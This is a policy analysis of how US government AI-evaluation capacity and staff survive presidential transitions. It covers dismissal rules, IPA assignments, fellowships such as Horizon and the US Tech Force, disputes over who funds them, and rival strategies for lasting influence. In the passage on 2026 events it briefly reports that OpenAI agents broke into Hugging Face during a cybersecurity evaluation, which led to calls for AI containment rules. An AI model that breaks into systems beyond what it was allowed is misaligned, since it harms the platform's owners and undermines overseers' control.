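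As with insulated agencies, the democratic case for letting a president dismiss officials is weaker for people who test models than for people who write rules. An engineer who measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon should get the same answer under any president. If the president can dismiss that engineer's manager at will, the manager has a reason to prefer answers that suit the White House, and outsiders may not notice the bias while the publication of model reviews is paused.

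Making officials easier to remove could also help people who worry about advanced AI. A president who shared their concern could use Schedule Policy/Career to replace senior officials who were blocking new safety requirements. The president who takes office in January 2029 will be able to remove every job from the schedule by executive order, much as Biden revoked its predecessor in 2021. Repealing the regulation behind it would take longer, and a new president might delay doing so to keep the power to dismiss people in 8,000 senior career jobs.

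## Fellowships, rotations and temporary appointments

Governments also bring in specialists temporarily. Some become government employees, while others work in a government office but stay employed by a university, charity or company. They can often start sooner than permanent staff but have much less protection against dismissal.

### Borrowing staff from other employers

Since 1970 the Intergovernmental Personnel Act has let federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations. The agency, the home employer and the person sign a written agreement, and the person must have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an agency doesn't need OPM's approval and can pay all, some or none of the cost. A non-profit that an agency has certified as eligible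 can therefore lend a specialist free of charge.

An IPA assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by two more. Either organisation can end it at any time. Whoever ends it should give 30 days' notice and a reason "where possible" (eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, 2006). Ending an assignment is far easier than dismissing a permanent employee, but the agreement should let the person return to their old job or a comparable one, which few dismissed civil servants can do.

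Borrowed staff may lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but they may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. The National Science Foundation (NSF) still wasn't observing that limit three years after the Office of Personnel Management had spelled it out. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that borrowed staff, known as rotators, held 27 of the agency's 279 supervisory posts in October 2024. They included six of the eight assistant directors and half of the 36 division directors, so a temporary post can carry more authority than most permanent ones.

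Britain has a similar arrangement, called a secondment, and companies can also send staff this way. The outside employer normally keeps the person on its payroll, and the department may refund the cost. Most secondments last two years or less, and either organisation can usually end one early. A British secondee is less exposed to an election than an American one, because the civil servant who asked for them will probably still be in the job afterwards. Secondees from AI companies have a conflict of interest if they help to test or regulate the employer they will return to.

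### Temporary government employees

David Sacks advised Trump as a special government employee. People in this category can work for the government, paid or unpaid, for up to 130 days in any 365-day period, so it suits advisers who want to keep an outside job. Agencies also hire "intermittent experts." NPR's *National Science Foundation fires roughly 10% of its workforce* (2025) describes them as temporary, at-will employees with specialist knowledge.

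The Presidential Management Fellows programme was the government's best-known route for new graduates with advanced degrees. OPM chose the finalists, and agencies then decided whom to hire for two years and could then keep them permanently. Jimmy Carter created the programme by executive order in 1977. It survived six changes of party in the White House before Trump ordered its closure in February 2025, a month after the seventh.

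The US Digital Corps is much smaller, with 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. Through it, the General Services Administration hires early-career technologists and lends them to other agencies for two years.

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, four times as many as Biden's AI hiring drive hired in its first year. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* gives expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), OPM's director said almost every agency was willing to take part.

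OPM advertises U.S. Tech Force jobs and screens the applicants, and partner companies can nominate their own employees. Each agency then chooses, employs and pays its fellows. At the Commerce Department, fellows serve for two years, or four at most. The department's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) tells managers that fellows have no right to another federal job when their term ends. The department can also dismiss them early for misconduct, poor performance or "administrative reasons", a phrase that could cover a new secretary's change of priorities.

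Most of the US Tech Force's planned work is modernising old computer systems. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests adding frontier model evaluation, partly because it would attract good applicants. In June 2026, Trump's Order 14409 gave OPM 60 days to expand the programme's hiring of cybersecurity specialists, a small step towards security work. The Washington Times (2026) noted that this provision was new in the version he signed.

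Three days later, Trump's national security memorandum on AI established an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government. The White House announced it without saying how many people would join, who would pay them or when officials could call on them. If members keep their security clearances between assignments, officials could bring specialists back much more quickly.

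### Fellows with outside funding

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid for Horizon's first fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) describes the terms for 2027 fellows. They train part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays ordinary fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000 a year, but the host directs all their work.

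A placement lasts 12 months and may be renewed for a second term. Someone who starts in an agency in summer 2027 and renews for a year would have about six months left when a new president takes office in January 2029.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and in agencies for almost as long, usually for a year at a time. TechCongress does the same for technologists, but only in Congress.

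| Route | Employer and payer | Usual length | Who can end it early | Limits on authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel Act assignment | Home employer or agency; they agree who pays | Up to two years, plus two | Agency or home employer | Can't rate, reward or discipline federal staff |
| Special government employee | Agency, sometimes without pay | 130 days in any 365 | Agency | Conflict-of-interest rules |
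| Presidential Management Fellow (to 2025) | Agency | Two years | Agency | Those of the post |
| US Digital Corps | General Services Administration | Two years | The government | Host agency directs the work |
| US Tech Force | Agency | Two years, four at most | Agency | Agency leaders set the work |
| Horizon fellow | Horizon | 12 months, renewable | Host or Horizon | Host directs the work |
| British secondee | Outside employer; department may refund the cost | Up to two years | Department or employer | Set by the department |

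### What the success rates measure

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for potential donors, puts the share at 100%, probably because fewer fellows had finished when it was written. Both figures come from Horizon or its supporters. They also seem to include jobs at think tanks, so they don't show how many fellows stayed in government.

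Neither figure has a comparison group. Suppose 90 of 100 fellows work in policy two years later, but so do 75 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship would then account for about 15 of the 90, because the other 75 would probably have found policy jobs anyway. Horizon could estimate the fellowship's effect by tracking its runners-up.

Horizon also says that nearly all of its fellows find a host. LawAI reports that in the last ten years of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, on average half of the finalists never got a federal post. Money may explain much of the gap. Hosts pay nothing towards a Horizon fellow's salary, while an agency that hired a Presidential Management Fellow had to pay the fellow's salary and give OPM an $8,000 fee. Slow federal hiring also gave finalists time to take other jobs. The rates aren't directly comparable because Horizon is far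 smaller and can place people outside government.

### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted the government to license AI developers, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

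Some critics objected to the funder's financial ties. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Others objected to the funder's ideas. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would entrench the largest companies.

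Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't select applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and didn't direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that its grant to OpenAI was for safety research and that strict rules would burden the largest developers most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

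The objection about ideas is harder to answer than the one about profit. A funder can influence policy without instructing fellows, by deciding which kinds of expert Congress can have for free. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the language about shared interests.

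Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, so Lazzaro's (2023) summary in Fortune of the Politico report as an account of covert influence is only partly fair. It was harder to see who ultimately paid the fellows, and David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, called for full disclosure.

AI companies have also paid for fellows more directly. A news report reposted on the forum belfry.rip describes a group of AAAS congressional AI fellows with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Stretton's objection applies more strongly to these fellows than to Horizon's, because the companies would have to follow any rules Congress wrote.

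The dispute returned when export controls on AI chips became contentious. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The article also cited a source close to Horizon who said that fellows disagree about export controls and some have publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI.

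Outside funding protects a fellow's salary from budget cuts, but it can also make a new administration distrust the fellow, much as Collin Burns's past at Anthropic reportedly counted against him. An official could remove such a fellow by ending an agreement, without having to dismiss anyone.

### The proposal to audit temporary fellows

The U.S. Senate bill of February 2026 to codify the US institute responds to these worries. It defines a "temporary fellow" broadly, as anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow could do AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would both have to certify that the fellow would perform no "inherently governmental" functions, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees should do it. A fellow could probably run a test on a model,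 but probably couldn't decide whether the government should restrict it.

The agency would send each certificate to the White House budget office and to the leaders of four congressional committees. Every year its inspector general would report how many fellows it used, what they did and who paid them.

MeriTalk lists two Democrats and two Republicans as sponsors. One of them, Todd Young, had a Horizon fellow in 2023, although his spokesperson said the fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the larger draft from June, has a section with the same title.

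The Senate's version wouldn't reach the fellows who caused the dispute of 2023, because it covers agencies and not congressional offices. Tech Force fellows would also be exempt, even those whom AI companies had nominated, because they are federal employees. For Congress, AGI's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) include a study of how the House could keep better track of its fellows. (AGI here stands for the American Governance Institute.)

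The audits would answer the complaint about disclosure with modest extra paperwork. But the certificates would also give each new administration a list of the outsiders working on AI, which it could use as easily to end a project as to keep it staffed through the transition.

### Do temporary posts disappear first?

NSF is the best place to test this, because it had permanent staff, borrowed staff (rotators) and at-will staff when Trump returned to office. At first the rotators did better than some permanent staff. NSF signalled on 4 February 2025 that it was planning layoffs, and the next day it renewed its rotators' appointments. Beyer (2025), a Democratic congressman, complained that the renewals put career programme officers at greater risk.

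Two weeks later NSF dismissed 170 people. According to AIP, 86 were probationary employees and 84 were intermittent experts. Scientific American's *National Science Foundation Mass Firings Go Beyond Trump’s Orders, Sparking Outrage* reported that the cuts went further than the administration had demanded. In March, after a judge ruled that OPM couldn't direct other agencies' layoffs, NSF reinstated 84 probationary employees, who had been on track for permanent status, and gave them back pay. *NSF Reinstating Probationary Employees* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the reinstatement didn't cover the experts.

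The rotators' advantage didn't last. NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a memo of 9 May, announced that the agency would cut its temporary workforce by 81%, from 368 people to about 70, mostly by letting appointments expire. NSF also cut its senior executive posts by 59%, from 143 to 59, but some of those posts were vacant and many of the executives could move to other jobs at the agency.

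Temporary staff lost more in the end, but NSF reserved the 70 remaining places for key leaders and for work on the president's priorities, which included AI. A temporary AI specialist may therefore have been safer than a permanent employee in the education division that NSF was closing.

The Digital Corps is a partial counterexample. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class yet, and Trump's OPM director spoke at the ceremony (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so these fellows probably joined under Biden in 2024. They finished their terms even though their agency had closed 18F, its better-known technology team. But in early 2026 LawAI still described the 2024 cohort as the most recent. The programme therefore seems to have kept its fellows without replacing them, which can end a temporary programme without any dismissals.

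The Trump administration closed the Presidential Management Fellows programme and created the Tech Force. Both offered two-year jobs to people early in their careers, so Trump's officials accepted temporary posts in general but wanted to choose the purpose and the people themselves. A Democratic president could close the Tech Force in 2029 because, like the fellows programme, it has no statute of its own.

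### Leaving, waiting and returning

The opposite claim is that temporary posts last better because the people in them can leave, wait outside government and return under a friendlier leader. Jason Matheny's career shows how this can work. He founded a technology think tank at Georgetown University in 2019, during Trump's first term. He then worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House, and later led RAND, a much larger research organisation. Jeff Alstott also moved from the Biden White House to RAND. Both men could keep working on the subject without a government post. At RAND, Alstott drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI and shared it with about 40 congressional staff.

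Nobody seems to have tracked how often AI specialists return to government, and a few careers don't show it. Horizon began in 2022, so its alumni have seen only one change of president. Most of those now outside government have had no friendlier administration to return to. Others may not want to go back, as Deirdre Mulligan predicted after the losses of 2025.

Returning also takes time. LawAI estimates that ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days and a security clearance two to six months or more. If the agency started the clearance only after making an offer, someone who applied for a post on 20 January 2029 might get the offer at the end of April and the clearance between the end of June and the end of October, or later. The new administration could have made many of its first decisions on AI by then.

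LawAI suggests giving Tech Force alumni the right to apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, as Peace Corps volunteers can. If the right lasted three years, someone who finished in spring 2028 could use it until spring 2031, well into the next presidential term. A president could grant or withdraw the right by executive order.

Even when people come back, the office may no longer be able to do the same work. Suppose a university lends a researcher to the US institute in July 2028, and a new commerce secretary ends the arrangement the following February. The researcher goes back to a secure job and may return four years later with more experience. In the meantime, though, the institute can't run the tests that only this researcher knew how to run, and its agreements with AI companies may lapse.

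### Congress and the executive branch

A new president's hiring policy can affect every agency at once. Trump froze federal hiring on his first day in office in 2025 and extended the freeze until 15 October, with some exceptions. A fellow whose year in an agency ended that August would have struggled to get a permanent job there. The freeze didn't apply to Congress, where each of the 535 voting members hires their own staff. A fellow whose host loses an election can look for a place in another member's office, and moving is easier if a fellowship programme pays the salary.

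Congressional posts carry other risks. A party loses committee staff when it loses its majority, and a member can end a placement at any time. But a programme can spread that risk by placing fellows with both parties. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones. A programme can't do the same with agency placements, because every agency head answers to the same president.

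Placements in agencies and in Congress also offer different work. Open Philanthropy told applicants that fellows in agencies would write policy documents, brief senior officials and coordinate with other departments. Fellows in Congress would research policy and explain technology to members, and according to Politico they also draft legislation. Congress would therefore suit someone who wanted to help write the US institute into law, but not someone who wanted to test frontier models, because the agreements that give the government early access to those models are with the institute.

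The two routes may also differ in how easily a fellow can stay on. Politico reported in 2023 that the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its AI fellow full-time. OPM's guidance discourages agencies from doing the same with borrowed staff, because Congress created the Personnel Act programme for temporary exchanges, not career changes. An agency that wants to keep a borrowed specialist should expect them to apply for a federal job like anyone else. If a hiring freeze is in force when the assignment ends, the agency may have no job to advertise.

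## Competing strategies for building influence that lasts

People who work on AI policy disagree about how to make influence in government last, and several of them recommend the kind of work they do themselves. Some want to get a statute passed as early as possible. Others would prepare proposals outside government and wait for a crisis, spread specialists across many offices, or use the influence they have now before they lose it. They also disagree about whether to talk about "safety" or "security".

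### How quickly influence runs out

A simple calculation helps to compare these strategies, although the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an office loses a quarter of its influence each year as people leave and contacts lapse, and each political transition leaves it with a fraction r of the rest. After t years and n transitions, the share that remains is:

0.75ᵗ × rⁿ

After four years without a transition, about 32% remains. A transition that preserves 40% of that would leave about 13%, and one that preserves 80% would leave about 25%.

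The result depends heavily on when the influence will be needed. Many strategists expect a critical period in which governments make their most important decisions about advanced AI, but disagree about when it will come. The table counts from December 2026 and assumes new presidents take office after about two and six years. In the last two columns, the office also regains ten percentage points of its original influence each year, perhaps by recruiting well or proving useful.

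| Critical period | Transitions first | 40% left each time | 80% left each time | 40% left, with recovery | 80% left, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | None | 75% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| In four years | One | 13% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| In ten years | Two | 0.9% | 3.6% | 32% | 39% |

Someone who expects the critical period within a year has little reason to worry about the next president and should care more about keeping the office's engineers and its access to companies through 2027. Someone who expects it in ten years should care most about whether the office can rebuild. If it can, about a third of the office remains by then even if both transitions go badly, compared with almost nothing if it can't.

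Internal turnover also deserves as much attention as elections. If the office lost 12.5% a year instead of 25%, it would keep about 23% of its influence after four years and a bad transition, almost as much as it would keep after a good transition with 25% annual losses.

Besides ignoring recovery, the formula wrongly treats the losses as independent. A hostile new leader can speed up resignations for years afterwards, while an office that has already lost its political contacts has fewer left to lose at an election. Influence can also recover without any effort by the office. In mid-2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a revival of interest in advanced AI that seemed more durable than the wave of spring 2023. A single number also hides mixed results, such as the US institute gaining access to more companies under Trump while losing influence over the main decisions.

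### Winning a statute early

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that drafted its own bill to license advanced AI. He argues that only Congress can override the largest companies and make decisions that will still matter in the critical period. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe (2025) argues against waiting until researchers know more, because AI will be changing even faster by then. He estimates that the policies his group supported would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Even a law that later became obsolete would protect people in the meantime.

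Others worry that an early law would last but regulate the wrong things. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the US institute into law and fund it, but to let regulators define "frontier model" and update the definition.

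Green-Lowe's bill had a similar safeguard, an office whose only job would be to keep the technical thresholds up to date. The disagreement is over how much to regulate now. Winter and Bullock would start with measures that cost companies little, such as reporting duties and whistleblower protections, while the government builds the capacity to do more. They think the government should start building that capacity at once, because hiring experts and arranging secure testing takes years.

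Some of Trump's allies also want a statute. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to authorize the US institute, partly to guard its mission against "political turnover", and to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. The paper also proposes barring the US institute from work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in case a future administration tried to impose such work. Moe would expect a group to seek this kind of insulation when it thinks it may soon lose power.

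How much a statute would help depends on when the critical period comes. Either House text could protect the institute through the 2029 transition, but both have end dates, so neither would cover a critical period ten years away unless Congress renewed it.

### Waiting for a scare

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that laws tend to come in short bursts separated by long quiet periods. He called this "punctuated equilibria", borrowing the idea from Caleb Watney of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Nothing may happen for a while, but then AI becomes more capable, something frightens or hurts people, and Congress suddenly wants a stronger institute.

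*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a forum essay named after the economist, recommends that advocates prepare detailed proposals, wait for a crisis that fits them, and then point out that they had predicted it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, the month after the attacks of September 2001, and approved a huge bank rescue three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Without a crisis, even popular measures can stall. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* notes that a bill requiring DNA makers to screen their orders had waited more than seven months in committee, although hardly anyone opposed it.

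The events of 2026 support only part of this argument. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by late August the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill and get a committee vote in September. He could move that quickly because the bill already existed. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. But Trump opposed regulation, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed any such law by early December.

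Trump had responded to the spring's alarm over models that were good at hacking, but only with an executive order. So a scare can produce a burst of activity without producing anything durable. Believers in the theory could answer that these scares were too small, but that claim is testable only if they say in advance how large a scare would be enough.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that advocates can count on a useful crisis. Near misses rarely make national news. After a cyberattack or an epidemic, investigators may take so long to discover AI's part that the political moment has passed. There was no such delay after the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. Leicht also thinks the first big shock may concern deepfakes or lost jobs. Politicians would then turn to unions and other groups that safety advocates have neglected, and the positions they took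 might be hard to change later.

An office also loses influence while it waits for a scare. If a large enough scare has a 20% chance of arriving each year, an office that loses a quarter of its influence a year would have, on average, about 37% left by the time the scare came, even without a transition. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the same influence could achieve at least 2.7 times as much after the scare as before it. If the chance were 50% a year, the office would have 60% left on average, and its influence would need to achieve about 1.7 times as much.

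These strategies will soon be tested again. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht predicted a brief opportunity right after the 2026 midterm elections, before the next round of primaries. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) agrees that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but points out that their bills would have to survive Trump's veto.

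### Keeping expertise outside government

A think tank's draft bill loses value more slowly than an official's contacts, which is one reason to keep some expertise outside government. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar program in which technologists would keep their jobs and serve part-time as special government employees. It suggests that Congress authorize $100 million for a trial at the Pentagon. Trump's reserve of AI experts, established in June 2026, shows that the idea can appeal to both sides.

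Outside organisations can disappear too. A former CAIP employee writes in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. But CAIP ran out of money in June 2025 and stopped most of its work. The former employee blames both hiring mistakes and funders who prefer research to advocacy, and admits that nobody really knows how much CAIP achieved.

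The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lasted a much shorter time than the US institute has, and it closed without a hostile president forcing it to. CAIP said it would need about $150,000 a month to start again. Its files can help a successor, but the trust its staff built with congressional offices is harder to pass on. Outside expertise is therefore a useful backup for a government office only if somebody pays for it in years when the issue gets little attention.

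### Using influence at once

Dean Ball spent a few months of 2025 as an adviser in the White House science office, where he was the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he says that titles mattered little below the top rank and that people gained influence by being useful in meetings. The White House chief of staff could look only about ten days ahead, so advice had to be ready at once. His interviewer had just spoken to former Biden officials who wished they had felt more urgency about their limited time to set the president's agenda.

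Ball left soon after finishing the plan, but the plan still gave the US institute work to do. The America First Policy Institute counts 15 tasks for the US institute in the plan, from testing models for chemical and biological risks to writing standards for secure data centres. Ball might have achieved less by staying for years to protect his position.

Ball's example is harder to follow for someone who disagrees with the president. Ball says that White House recruiters asked candidates to predict what position the president would take on issues they had never discussed with him. An adviser who mainly wanted to slow AI development would have struggled to give convincing answers. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order within a day of taking office, which shows how quickly a new president can undo an executive order.

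Good advice can increase an adviser's influence, so it may be wrong to think of influence as something that advising uses up. A tester who finds a serious flaw before a product launch will probably get more invitations afterwards. Advisers lose influence when they use it to demand something the other side doesn't want. It therefore makes sense for them to be useful all the time and to save difficult requests for when they have a chance of succeeding.

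### One office or many

Nobody can be sure which office will matter next. Ball's office gained several AI projects in May 2025 because Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council. Anyone who had focused only on the council would have lost influence that month, while someone with contacts in both places could have carried on. Ball found it very useful to visit in person the agencies he worked with.

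Suppose advocates have five people in government, each with a 40% chance of keeping their post through a transition. The chance that at least one stays is 92% if the five outcomes are independent, but only 40% if a single decision settles all five. On average two people stay either way, so spreading them across posts that are decided separately mainly reduces the risk of losing everyone.

Five posts in five federal agencies are much less independent than they look, because all five agencies answer to the same president. Posts in Congress, state governments and foreign institutes spread the risk better.

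Scattering people across departments also has drawbacks. The America First Policy Institute calls the US institute the government's "densest concentration of AI talent", and a team can run tests that its members couldn't run in separate departments. Isolated specialists are also easier to ignore. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* points out that agencies can wait for technologists on fixed terms to leave. One strong team with a few well-placed allies elsewhere is probably better than either extreme.

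### Did "security" save the work or narrow it?

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. An office with "safety" in its name was an obvious target for his government. Shortly before Trump took office, participants at a meeting held by CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, had predicted that common efforts to advance AI in government would probably continue "even if described differently". The US institute's testing roughly followed that prediction, continuing under a different description.

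The language of security also won the institute allies it would otherwise have struggled to find. The America First Policy Institute has asked for it to receive up to $100 million a year, a request that is hard to imagine for an "AI Safety Institute". But the think tank's plan would also narrow the institute's work to national security and objective measurement. The plan's table of priorities includes helping companies ask for deregulation and opposing foreign rules, but doesn't mention the danger that people might lose control of an AI system.

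Security language brings other risks. It makes secrecy easier to justify, and it invites intelligence agencies to take over the work. Leicht thinks parts of the safety movement have already gone too far with security language, which would leave them with few allies if the first crisis were about jobs.

The British institute has kept its research on alignment and control under the name "security", so an office can adopt that name without dropping the work. The Japanese, Canadian and South Korean institutes survived with "safety" in their names, but none faced a government as hostile to the word as Trump's. In Washington, the new name probably helped protect the testing. The office's work narrowed mainly because of the new mission statement that came with the name.

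Advocates can honestly present an AI safety policy in terms of a government's other goals if the policy really serves them. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends policies that reduce AI risks and also serve such goals, for example preparing for attacks on power grids. She warns against inventing a second purpose just to get a safety policy through. An official who discovers the pretence is unlikely to trust the next proposal.

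### Parties, companies and funders

In the comments on Green-Lowe's essay, one reader argued that Biden's AI order turned a fairly neutral subject into something Republicans opposed. Another thought their opposition was real but weak. Green-Lowe attributed the opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He said the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear Trump's position. The unanimous committee vote on the US institute a year later suggests he was right about them, at least on voluntary testing.

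He recommends finding sponsors from both parties for every bill and hiring staff from both. He thinks advocates were careless to push for an executive order, which needs no support from the other party. A commenter replied that an order appeals to anyone who thinks time is short and Congress won't act, and that Biden's had made safety testing more prominent. The choice again depends on timelines, because an order that lasts 15 months is worth a lot if the critical period comes within a year, but much less if it comes in ten years and the other party still resents the order.

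Ties to a company can be just as damaging. The White House reportedly objected to Collin Burns because of his past at Anthropic. A company's quarrels can also hurt its allies inside government. During the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026, an official told Axios that some people in the administration who had argued for giving the company a chance were now having doubts. The administration also took offence when Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom officials considered a "radical Democrat", which made the dispute partisan as well.

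Dependence on one funder is less visible, but it affects the debate about strategy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for Horizon's first fellows. It employs Watney, the source of Bullock's idea about bursts, and is the main funder of Transformer, which reported the idea. Agreement within such a small circle is weaker evidence than it looks, though the idea may still be right. A new administration that distrusted the funder could also easily come to distrust everyone in the circle.
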